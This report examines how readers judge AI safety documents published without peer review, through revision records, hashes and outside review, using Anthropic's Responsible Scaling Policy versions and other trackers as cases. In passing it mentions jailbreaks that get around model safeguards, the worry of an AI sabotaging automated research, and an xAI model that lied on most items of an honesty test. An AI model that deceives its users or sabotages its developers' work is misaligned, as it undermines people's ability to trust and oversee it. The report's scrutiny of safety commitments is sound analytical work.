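# Credibility signals for AI safety documents published without peer review: versioning, licensing and provenance

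## What these documents are and what a credibility signal can show

AI safety documents are the policies, test reports and papers in which AI developers, research institutes and individual researchers describe how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and what to do about it. Most come directly from their authors, with no journal or academic body vouching for the content. Most readers cannot check the content themselves, so they rely on credibility signals, which are visible features that they take as evidence that a document is trustworthy, such as a list of past versions, a well-known author or an outside reviewer's report.

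### Who publishes what

The best-known kind is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test its AI models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023. By December 2025, the evaluation nonprofit METR had counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protections, and eight name conditions for halting a model's development. All twelve provide for updating the text in some way. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, credit these frameworks with laying the groundwork for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Californian law now requires large developers to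 publish a framework.

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, to report on the testing and safeguards of that one model. They follow no common format. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards (descriptions that developers post with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face), and counted 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings. Readers comparing two such documents first have to work out which parts correspond.

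A risk report periodically assesses a developer's models together. Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Much of the content overlaps with system cards, but a risk report also gives an overall judgement of how much risk remains after the safeguards and explains whether and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic's first report under this scheme, issued in February 2026, is more than a hundred pages long, and its table of contents lists one appendix only as redacted. Anthropic's staff draft the reports, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve them. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but complain that the company is still "grading its own homework".

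Their article is itself a policy paper, a text that analyses or proposes rules for AI. Such papers come mostly from think tanks and universities. This one appeared on the blog of GovAI, a research institute, under a notice that posts represent their authors' views and not the organisation's. The authors thank eight named people for comments and note what they added on 17 March 2026. A reader can learn a fair amount from these details, but not whether the analysis is right.

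Researchers also circulate preprints, which are papers they make public before or without peer review. They usually post them on arXiv, a free repository at Cornell University. Some write posts on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where other users comment on them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) acknowledge in *AI Safety for Everyone* that their survey of mainly peer-reviewed work left out a significant portion of the field. Companies also publish research on their own websites. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open index of scholarly work, and had to collect them from the company's site.

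### What peer review checks, and why most of these documents skip it

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to experts in the field, who criticise it and advise on whether to publish. AISTATS, a machine learning conference, uses a review form on which reviewers judge whether the theoretical arguments and empirical methods are sound. Reviewers work from the manuscript and are rarely expected to rerun the experiments. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, does not require them to read the supplementary material. Reviewers also don't check a year later whether the authors kept a promise. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, also lists inconsistency, miscalibration and bias among the faults of peer review.

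The peer review of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives some idea of what referees can and cannot get from a developer. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek's researchers clarified the kinds of training data they had used, said more about the model's safety and toned down language that made it sound human. Some people also suspected that R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied this to the referees but did not publish the training data, and one referee, Lewis Tunstall, said he could not be completely sure. He pointed to other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method, which suggested that DeepSeek had not needed to copy OpenAI's models.

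Many errors get past peer reviewers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables, in 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from NeurIPS, the conference ICLR and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper. Depending on the venue, between 24% and 36% of papers had at least one flagged error that could affect how a reader interprets or reuses the work. The researchers checked 316 flagged errors by hand and confirmed 263. The tool caught 60% of the 90 errors they planted as a test, so the true average is probably higher than 4.7. The study has no matching count for unreviewed papers, so it does not show how much review helps.

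The obstacles to peer review of company documents are mostly practical. A system card has to be ready on release day, whereas DeepSeek's paper took from January to September 2025 to go from preprint to publication in *Nature*. NeurIPS caps the main content of a submission at nine pages. Developers also withhold material. Anthropic's reasons for redacting a risk report include trade secrets, legal limits on disclosure, personal privacy and information that someone could use to cause harm. A safety framework is largely a set of promises, which an academic referee has no obvious way to test.

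Researchers who want review often lack a suitable venue. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, managing editors of a new journal for AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), argue in *An alignment journal coming soon* that some kinds of work have no pool of qualified reviewers at any existing venue. A companion post, *An alignment journal features and policies*, describes traditional journals as slow and often unfamiliar with the subject, machine learning conferences as favouring short-term gains in capability, and forums as fast but giving deep expert scrutiny only to the most popular work. The editors have an interest in finding existing venues inadequate, but their complaint about rushed conference reviewers is plausible because submissions to ICLR rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, according to Bianchi and colleagues.

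### Four questions about a document

A reader deciding whether to trust a document may be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

Integrity means that the text is what the publisher put out, unaltered. Someone quoting Anthropic's framework needs to know which of its nine versions they are reading. METR's *Published company policies* lists every version from September 2023 to the present one. METR rightly cautions that including a document in the index does not mean endorsing its substance. Authorship is a separate matter, because an unaltered file may still carry a false name or the logo of an institution that does not hold the views in it.

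Most people care mainly about whether a document is accurate, which is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. Strauss and colleagues consider independent verification of safety claims nearly impossible because only AI companies hold the user logs, incident reports and internal test results. Omissions are even harder to spot than errors. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a uniform record of AI test results to address the complaint that readers cannot identify what a report leaves out or trace a summary claim back to its evidence.

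Observance is whether the publisher does what it says, and it can be completely independent of accuracy. Anthropic undertakes to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept to its framework's main procedural commitments, and specifies that the review will cover procedure and not substantive outcomes. A clean result would mean that the company had followed its own steps, but its risk estimates could still be badly off.

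The common signals spread unevenly over these questions.

| Signal | Question it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Revision record (old versions, plus a changelog, the publisher's account of what changed) | Integrity; also observance, because it fixes which promise was in force | Whether any version is right |
| Hash (a short value computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes) | Integrity | Who wrote the file and whether it is right |
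| Open licence (a standing public permission to copy and share) | None directly; copies in other hands help with integrity | Almost everything else |
| Named authors | Authorship; accuracy only through their track record | Whether this text is up to their usual standard |
| Endorsement (public support from a named person or body) | Accuracy, at second hand | How closely the endorser read it |
| Outside review (examination by people the publisher does not employ) | Accuracy, or observance if the reviewers audit conduct | Whatever the reviewers could not see |

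### When a signal carries information

A signal is evidence of soundness only if unsound documents carry it less often than sound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Let S stand for "the document is sound", here in the sense of accurate, and E for "the document carries the signal". Then:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

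Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of documents are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones carry the signal. Out of 100 documents, 18 of the 20 sound ones and 24 of the 80 unsound ones carry it. The probability that a document with the signal is sound is therefore 18/42, or 43%. That is more than double the starting 20%, but the document is still more likely to be unsound than sound.

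If 85% of the unsound documents also carry the signal, 18 sound documents and 68 unsound ones have it, and the probability that a document with the signal is sound falls to 18/86, or 21%. The signal is now nearly worthless, even though it is as common among sound documents as before. Its absence is slightly more informative, since 2 of the 14 documents without it are sound, or 14%. In the original case, a missing signal was strong evidence against a document, because only 2 of the 58 documents without it were sound, or 3%.

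A signal's value depends mainly on the ratio between its rates among sound and unsound documents, 90 to 30 in one case and 90 to 85 in the other, and much less on how common it is overall. Suppose 10% of sound documents had passed some demanding outside review, but only 1% of unsound ones had. If a document started with a 20% probability of being sound, passing the review would raise that to 71%. Not having the review would lower it only to 19%, so its absence would be little reason to doubt the document. Real rates are hard to find because someone would first have to establish by other means which documents were sound.

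The ratio also depends on the question. Publishing a hash takes seconds whether a report is careful or careless, so its ratio for accuracy is close to one. Its ratio for integrity is enormous if the reader has the original hash from a source they trust, because an altered file will practically never produce the same hash.

Signals that are easy to add tend to move from the 30% case towards the 85% case, because publishers of weak documents add them too once readers reward them. The look of a scholarly paper has become a weaker signal in this way. 404 Media reported a flood of low-effort, AI-generated papers on arXiv, many of them, in arXiv's words, "little more than annotated bibliographies". In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv responded by requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere before submission.

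A credibility signal is informative when sending it is likely to hurt publishers of unsound documents more than publishers of sound ones. Expense alone does not meet this condition, since a company with a weak safety case can pay for a glossy hundred-page layout as easily as a company with a strong one. Public outside review can meet it if the reviewers are competent and free to publish what they find, because a developer with a weak report has more to lose by letting them in. A well-known researcher's name on a paper can also meet it, because the researcher's reputation suffers if the paper turns out to be wrong, at least where readers remember.

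People hold five views about where to place trust. Some most want a public revision record, so that anyone can see what a publisher promised and when the promise changed. Others look for cryptographic proof that a text existed at a given time and has not changed since. A third group favours open licences, so that outsiders are free to copy, keep and rework the documents. A fourth relies on the authors and endorsers who put their reputations behind a text, and a fifth believes that only outside review is enough. Many people combine several of these views but disagree about which signal should count most.

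## The case for a public revision record

Supporters of a public revision record start from the premise that a policy on AI has to change. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version in 2023. By the time of the post, they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. A company that never revised its first policy would end up testing for the wrong things or ignoring its own rules. Anthropic says it always planned the policy as a living document.

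A promise that a company can rewrite unnoticed gives readers little assurance. Supporters conclude that trust should rest on readers being able to see each change and hold the publisher accountable for it. They accept that a company may not get its policy right the first time. They expect a full record to be harder on unreliable publishers than on reliable ones, because a company that weakens a promise for a bad reason would face awkward questions from employees, customers, journalists and regulators, while a company with a good reason could explain it and lose little.

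The October 2024 update to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows a public revision record working roughly as intended. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of model tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It also lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, compared the old and new wording and judged the new rule weaker, but thought six months acceptable for the time being. Readers could see the old rule, the lapse, the new rule and the reason for the change, and judge it for themselves.

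Lawmakers have partly adopted this view. California requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to provide a changelog stating how and why their frameworks changed.

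### The parts of the record

A version number lets two people check that they are discussing the same text. It also gives a rough idea of the size of a change, although each company decides for itself what counts as large. But a publisher can replace a file and keep the old number. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers and found that developers had replaced nine files with changed text under the same label or web address. Two readers who downloaded such a file a month apart could quote it accurately and still contradict each other.

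An effective date shows which promise applied on a given day, such as the day a company released a model, but not how much warning readers had. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to updating the public text before any change took effect, whereas *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows it to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. Readers can also mistake the date of a web page for the date of the policy. Anthropic's policy page, which also carries other safety news, has a last-updated date of 2 December 2026, but the current version of the policy is still the one from 8 July.

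The changelog is the quickest part to read and the easiest to slant, because the publisher chooses what to mention. Anthropic keeps one on the policy's web page and another at the end of the policy itself, and they don't always match. On the web page, Anthropic described version 3.1 as making two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance. In the policy's own changelog, it listed three points for the same version and wrote that the revised threshold for automated AI research involves "some substantive changes", although it again called the update mostly a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains a third account, a section with five headings on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

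A publisher cannot leave an edit out of a redline, provided that it compared the right two files. But a redline marks a corrected comma and a deleted promise the same way. Zhu notes that it does not show which changes are material or whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment. A redline helps least with a complete rewrite, where nearly every line is new.

Readers who have the old versions can compare them and check both the changelog and the redline. Anthropic keeps all nine versions of its policy online. It also publishes a list of planned safety work, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One entry covers a goal, set in February 2026, to build an in-house method of finding ways around the model's safeguards that would match or beat the company's public bounty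 programme. The entry gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026.

Publishers can also take old versions down. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts the framework. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but have no way to check it. Zhu looked for other missing files in the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, which supplied fourteen of the documents in the collection. Zhu could not find three versions known to have existed.

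Some authors go further and keep a document in a public repository, usually with the software Git. Each saved change, called a commit, records the edited lines, a date, an author's name and a short message, so readers can follow a sentence through every draft. Zhu keeps the study's data in such a repository and promises a public list of corrections. The commit history is only as reliable as the person who controls it, because that person can put any date and name on a commit and can rewrite or delete the history. An outsider could expose the rewriting, but only with a copy of the repository made earlier.

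When an author replaces a paper on the preprint server arXiv, the site numbers and dates the new version and keeps the earlier ones, so the author can't quietly swap the file. But arXiv doesn't mark the differences or require authors to explain them, and a link without a version number leads to the latest text. Someone who follows an old citation may find that the quoted sentence is gone.

For blog posts and forum articles, the record is often just a dated edit note, like the one Williams and Freund added to their analysis of version 3.0. Such notes depend entirely on the author's honesty and diligence. Stein-Perlman marked one criticism of Anthropic as wrong and kept the original wording in a footnote, but the note gives no date or explanation of the mistake.

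### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public history of any safety framework. As of early December 2026, version 3.4 is the latest.

| Version | Effective date | Redline | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Not applicable | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards; makes testing rules less specific; lengthens the testing interval |
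| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No | Adds a weapons threshold; splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise about defining tests for the next level |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | Excludes more insiders from a security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No | Rewrites the policy; ends the unilateral commitment to pause; introduces roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | Redefines the AI research threshold; states that the company remains free to pause |
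| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account, request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires public disclosure of redactions; narrows the circle of staff who see unredacted risk reports |

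With the old texts at hand, a reader can follow a single commitment through several revisions. One example is the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has rewritten often. Under version 2.0, a model would cross it by passing either of two tests. The first was being able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The second was causing a dramatic acceleration in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic defined that acceleration as two years of average progress in one. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. Version 2.1 split the two tests into separate thresholds with their own safeguards.

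Version 3.4 replaces the entry-level test with a threshold that requires either models that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The doubling is measured against both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, and it must plausibly result from automated research. In response to readers' questions, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and it accepts that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Whether or not the new definition is better, a reader can establish from the published texts alone that it requires much greater capability than an entry-level researcher's.

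### The footnote in version 2.2

The policy grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It included a security standard to protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

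Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still lists employees among the potential thieves whom the standard must stop, but a footnote excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Before this version, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections.

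Critics suspected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement because it could not meet it. The policy did not explain which systems "process model weights", so the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. The exclusion might also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal hacking groups, which remained in scope, often get in by taking over an employee's account. The critics acknowledged that Anthropic could have complied with the old wording throughout, perhaps through temporary measures, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell.

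Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons scenario behind ASL-3 involves many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and the company thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, and that its main worry about automated AI research was sabotage by the AI itself. Critics answered that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread widely. They also disputed the point about research, arguing that a less careful developer could steal such a model and use it to speed up its own work.

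The timing raised a wider disagreement. One defence was that companies understand a risk better as it comes closer, so an honest company might well find at the last minute that a requirement was stricter than necessary. Critics replied that the point of publishing a policy in advance is to let people object before the company applies it. One participant suggested a fixed period for public comment, which would meet that concern without forbidding late changes.

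The revision record provided most of what its supporters want. Anthropic published the redline and its reasons for the change, and critics were debating the exact wording within nine days. But they could not learn how many employees the footnote covered, why the change came that week, or whether the company had met the earlier standard. Those answers were in internal security assessments, which changelogs don't normally include.

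### The promise to define the next level

The release of Claude Opus 4 also drew attention to Anthropic's promise in version 1.0 to define each safety level, and the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it, by the time the company's models reached the level below. By May 2025 Anthropic was treating a model as ASL-3 but had not published a definition of the ASL-4 safeguards, and version 2.2 left the details for "a future update".

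Anthropic had announced that it was dropping its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, but not where most readers would look. On the policy's web page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as adding a weapons threshold, splitting the AI research threshold and committing the company to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The longer changelog inside the policy has one more sentence, in which Anthropic said it had decided "not to maintain" the commitment on evaluations. Critics first missed this in the main version history, then found it in a redline linked from the page.

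Critics saw this as a retreat from a central promise, made without proper notice. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to version 2.0, which had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards instead of classes of model. The company also noted that its policy did state which capabilities would require ASL-4, and that changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also explained in the changelog that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, so it was simpler to review the whole list at each upgrade.

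The reply is partly convincing, since a promise to define "the next level" makes less sense once levels no longer describe models. But the original promise covered warning-sign tests as well as capabilities, and the policy still lacked those tests. The changelog entry for version 2.0 does not mention the promise. Anthropic did not conceal the change, since it included a sentence about it in the policy. But it left that sentence off the web page, so the charge that it buried the change is fair.

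### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Under version 2.2, if a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. As worded in version 3.4, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures.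 In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not show that a model was safe or that it was dangerous, and this "zone of ambiguity" left the company unable to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, political interest had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which had found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

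Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the change a breach of promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, saw a flaw in letting companies write the rules and judge their own compliance. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy and defends the new one. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise would have triggered a costly slowdown, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Karnofsky sees the pressure as a reason to drop a rule that distorted the company's risk assessments, while Gallagher thinks it shows that someone outside the company should control the rule.

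Williams and Freund agree with the company on one point, that admitting its constraints is better than keeping commitments it would not follow. They worry, though, that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Defenders also argue that the policy never bound Anthropic as tightly as people came to believe. The old versions partly support this, since they contained an exception from the start, and it grew well before version 3.0. Version 1.0 allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. A footnote in version 2.0 lowered that bar considerably. Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if any competitor passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. In return, it would acknowledge the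 overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Stein-Perlman quoted both passages in 2024, but Anthropic did not mention this change in its changelog.

The revision record for version 3.0 was candid but hard to use. Anthropic explained the change of principle at length in a blog post, but the changelog entry is two sentences and a link to that post. The company also published no redline, although this was the biggest revision in the policy's history. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been nearly unreadable, and a list of the old commitments showing what happened to each would have served readers better.

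The written promise also does not settle how a company will behave. In version 3.1, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In November 2026, nine months after its policy stopped requiring a unilateral pause, the company unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which has a section on the company's "voluntary actions". The choice counts in the company's favour, but outsiders have no agreed condition for when a voluntary pause should end.

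These disputes arose in large part because Anthropic kept its old policies public, which let critics compare versions. A company that deletes its old policies is harder to embarrass, so the number of public controversies is a poor way to rank developers.

### Keeping the record from outside

A publisher can leave any change it likes out of its own record, so several organisations keep independent ones. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that logs edits to the companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. This is especially useful for tracking a developer such as xAI, which Zhu found had published no account of any of its framework revisions.

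Watchtower also compares promises with conduct. Gallagher describes how xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. Comparing versions of the policy would not have caught this, because the rule's text had not changed.

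The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, and some of its entries rest on disputed readings. In one case, OpenAI said a passage in its framework was ambiguous and did not require certain safeguards for a new coding model, but two outside commentators found no ambiguity. A tracker can publicise such a dispute but has no authority to settle it. Zhu adds that Watchtower has no defined measure of how much change it captures. A company with no recent entries may have changed nothing, or its changes may have gone unnoticed.

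Open Terms Archive relies on automation instead. Its collection on generative AI covers 56 documents from 12 services, and its software has captured each of them twice a day since 11 November 2025. It should detect an unannounced edit within about twelve hours, regardless of the version label, and miss only changes that the publisher reverses between two captures. However, the collection has nothing from before captures began, and captures sometimes fail, so the project asks volunteers to help restore them. The collection is meant for studying how providers regulate the use of their products, such as what customers may do with a chatbot. It would not reveal a change in a company's safety framework unless the framework was among the 56 documents.

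METR works by hand and concentrates on the frameworks themselves. Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had twelve entries in March 2025, and only those for Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a field for a later update. The index helps readers find the official versions, but they have to work out the differences between versions on their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares texts across companies, so it is better at showing that a developer lacks a commitment than at showing when a developer dropped one.

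METR showed on a small scale how to present changes over time by placing the August and November versions of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) side by side. The document is a model text for a hypothetical developer. Readers can see that the November version has a new changelog section and a blunter disclaimer. In August, METR wrote that the text did not necessarily represent its idea of a good framework, but by November it stated that it did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels. Passages on the same topic soon stop lining up, though, because METR shortened and renumbered parts of the text.

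Commercial trackers have also appeared. ConductAtlas (2026) captures companies' governance documents, gives each capture a date and a permanent identifier, and publishes the differences. Its identifiers do not follow the companies' own version numbering. It logged a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2026, when Anthropic's current version was still 3.4 from July. Most likely, the web page around the policy had changed. The service also records individual clauses, and it warned readers that it had not re-checked the wording of one clause, captured in July, against the October text.

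## The case for cryptographic proof of a text

A tracker such as ConductAtlas, a publisher's own list of old versions and the Internet Archive help only readers who trust their copies, because anyone who stores a file can also lose or alter it. Supporters of cryptographic proof want readers to be able to check a text without trusting the publisher, the website that hosts it or an archive.

Cryptographic proof of a text relies mainly on the hash. Someone who noted the hash of a safety framework in March can compute the hash of a copy found in December. If the two match, the copy is identical to the March file, even if it came from a stranger. A reader with the old hash could have detected any of the nine file replacements that Zhu found in seconds, but would have needed the old file to see what had changed.

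### How a hash function works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length. The same file always gives the same value, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. SHA3-224, for example, produces 224 bits, usually written as 56 digits and letters. It is part of the SHA-3 family, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2015. There are more possible files than possible values, so some files must share a value, and the method is secure only as long as nobody can find two that do.

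Cryptographers look for three properties in a hash function.

| Property | What should be infeasible | Work for a 224-bit hash |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Starting from a hash and finding a file that produces it | About 2^224 attempts |
| Second-preimage resistance | Starting from one file and finding a different file with the same hash | About 2^224 attempts |
| Collision resistance | Finding any two different files with the same hash | About 2^112 attempts |

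Collisions take far less work because the attacker can choose both files. A collection of n files contains about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^224 chance of matching. With 2^112 files (about 5 × 10^33), there are about 2^223 pairs, so a match becomes fairly likely. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes a second would still need roughly 165 million years to hash that many files.

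These figures assume that the function has no flaw that allows a shortcut. SHA-1, an older function, produces a 160-bit hash, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash after the equivalent of about 2^63 attempts, less than 1/100,000 of the expected number.

### Checking a downloaded document

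To check a document, a reader first gets its published hash from somewhere other than the site that supplies the file. The reader then downloads the file without re-saving it, because re-saving a PDF can change it invisibly. Using a hashing program, which most computers already have, the reader applies the same function as the publisher and compares the result with the published hash. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not why. Someone may have rewritten a promise or just exported the same text again.

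A hash printed inside the document protects very little. Adding the hash changes the file, so the publisher has to leave that part out of the calculation. A forger can alter the text and print a new hash calculated the same way. A hash on the same web page as the download has a similar weakness, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. It will reveal a damaged download, but not changes made by a determined attacker or by a publisher who wants to alter an earlier version.

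Anthropic's public dashboard of software vulnerabilities displays a checksum, a hash of the data behind the page (Anthropic, 2026). Readers can use it to check the page's figures against the downloadable record. But Anthropic controls both the page and the record and could change them together, so the checksum constrains the company only if outsiders keep earlier checksums.

### Committing to a secret text

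An author can also use a hash to prove possession of a text before publishing it:

1. The author finishes the text and saves it as a file.
2. The author publishes the file's hash where other people will keep copies of it, and keeps the file private.
3. Later, the author publishes the file.
4. Readers compute its hash and compare it with the earlier one.

This is a cryptographic commitment. It should hide the text until the third step, which requires preimage resistance, so that no one can work backwards from the hash. It should also stop the author from swapping in a different text, which requires collision resistance. Without it, a dishonest author could prepare two files with the same hash, one reporting that an AI model passed a safety test and the other that it failed, and later reveal whichever was convenient.

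A hash alone does not hide a short secret. Suppose a developer commits to whether its new model crossed a danger threshold by publishing the hash of a file that contains only "yes" or "no". Anyone can hash both words and see which result matches. Preimage resistance does not help, because an attacker has to try only two possibilities instead of 2^224. The developer can prevent this by putting a long random value in front of the answer before hashing it. With 256 random bits, an attacker would have to guess all of them as well as the answer. The developer later reveals the random value along with the answer, and readers hash the two together to check that the result matches the published hash.

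AI developers could use the same method for redacted documents. A company that publishes a risk report with passages blacked out could also publish a hash of the full report. A regulator who received the full text a year later could then confirm that the company had not rewritten the hidden passages. If the company hashed each passage separately, it could reveal one and keep the others secret. It would need to add a different secret random value to each short passage before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the text and check the guess against the hash.

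### The Mythos Preview commitments

Anthropic published fifteen cryptographic commitments on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, over 99% of which were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they listed SHA3-224 hashes of reports on some of the flaws and of code demonstrating them.

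Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the matching document once it had completed its disclosure process for that flaw, and no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting the flaw to the affected party. Anyone could then confirm from the hash that the company had held the document in April.

A footnote in the post acknowledges that the hashes don't show what the files contain, and that the files "could be empty". Outsiders can in fact rule out empty files, because an empty file always has the same SHA3-224 hash, beginning 6b4e0342, and none of the fifteen values matches it. But the files could still contain nonsense, or reports of flaws that do not exist. Until Anthropic reveals the files, the hashes are useful mainly because they create a public test that the company can fail.

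The post's explanation of the mathematics contains a small error. It relies on preimage resistance to keep the documents secret, which is right for long, unpredictable reports, but then states that "for similar reasons" Anthropic could not later reveal a different document with the same hash. Because Anthropic chose the documents itself, that guarantee depends on collision resistance, which would take about 2^112 attempts to break rather than 2^224. Even 2^112 is far out of reach, so the error does not weaken the commitments in practice.

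As of 17 July 2026, 101 days after publication, none of the fifteen hashes in the post had been replaced with a link. This did not necessarily break the promise, because the 135 days run from the date Anthropic reported each flaw, and Carlini and colleagues did not give those dates. For any flaw the company had reported by the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August at the latest.

If the planned links replace the hashes on the page, new readers will have nothing to compare the documents with. Anthropic could then link to any file, and only people with an older copy of the post would notice. Keeping each hash beside its link would help, although the check would still depend on outside copies of the April post.

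### From fifteen hashes to a ledger

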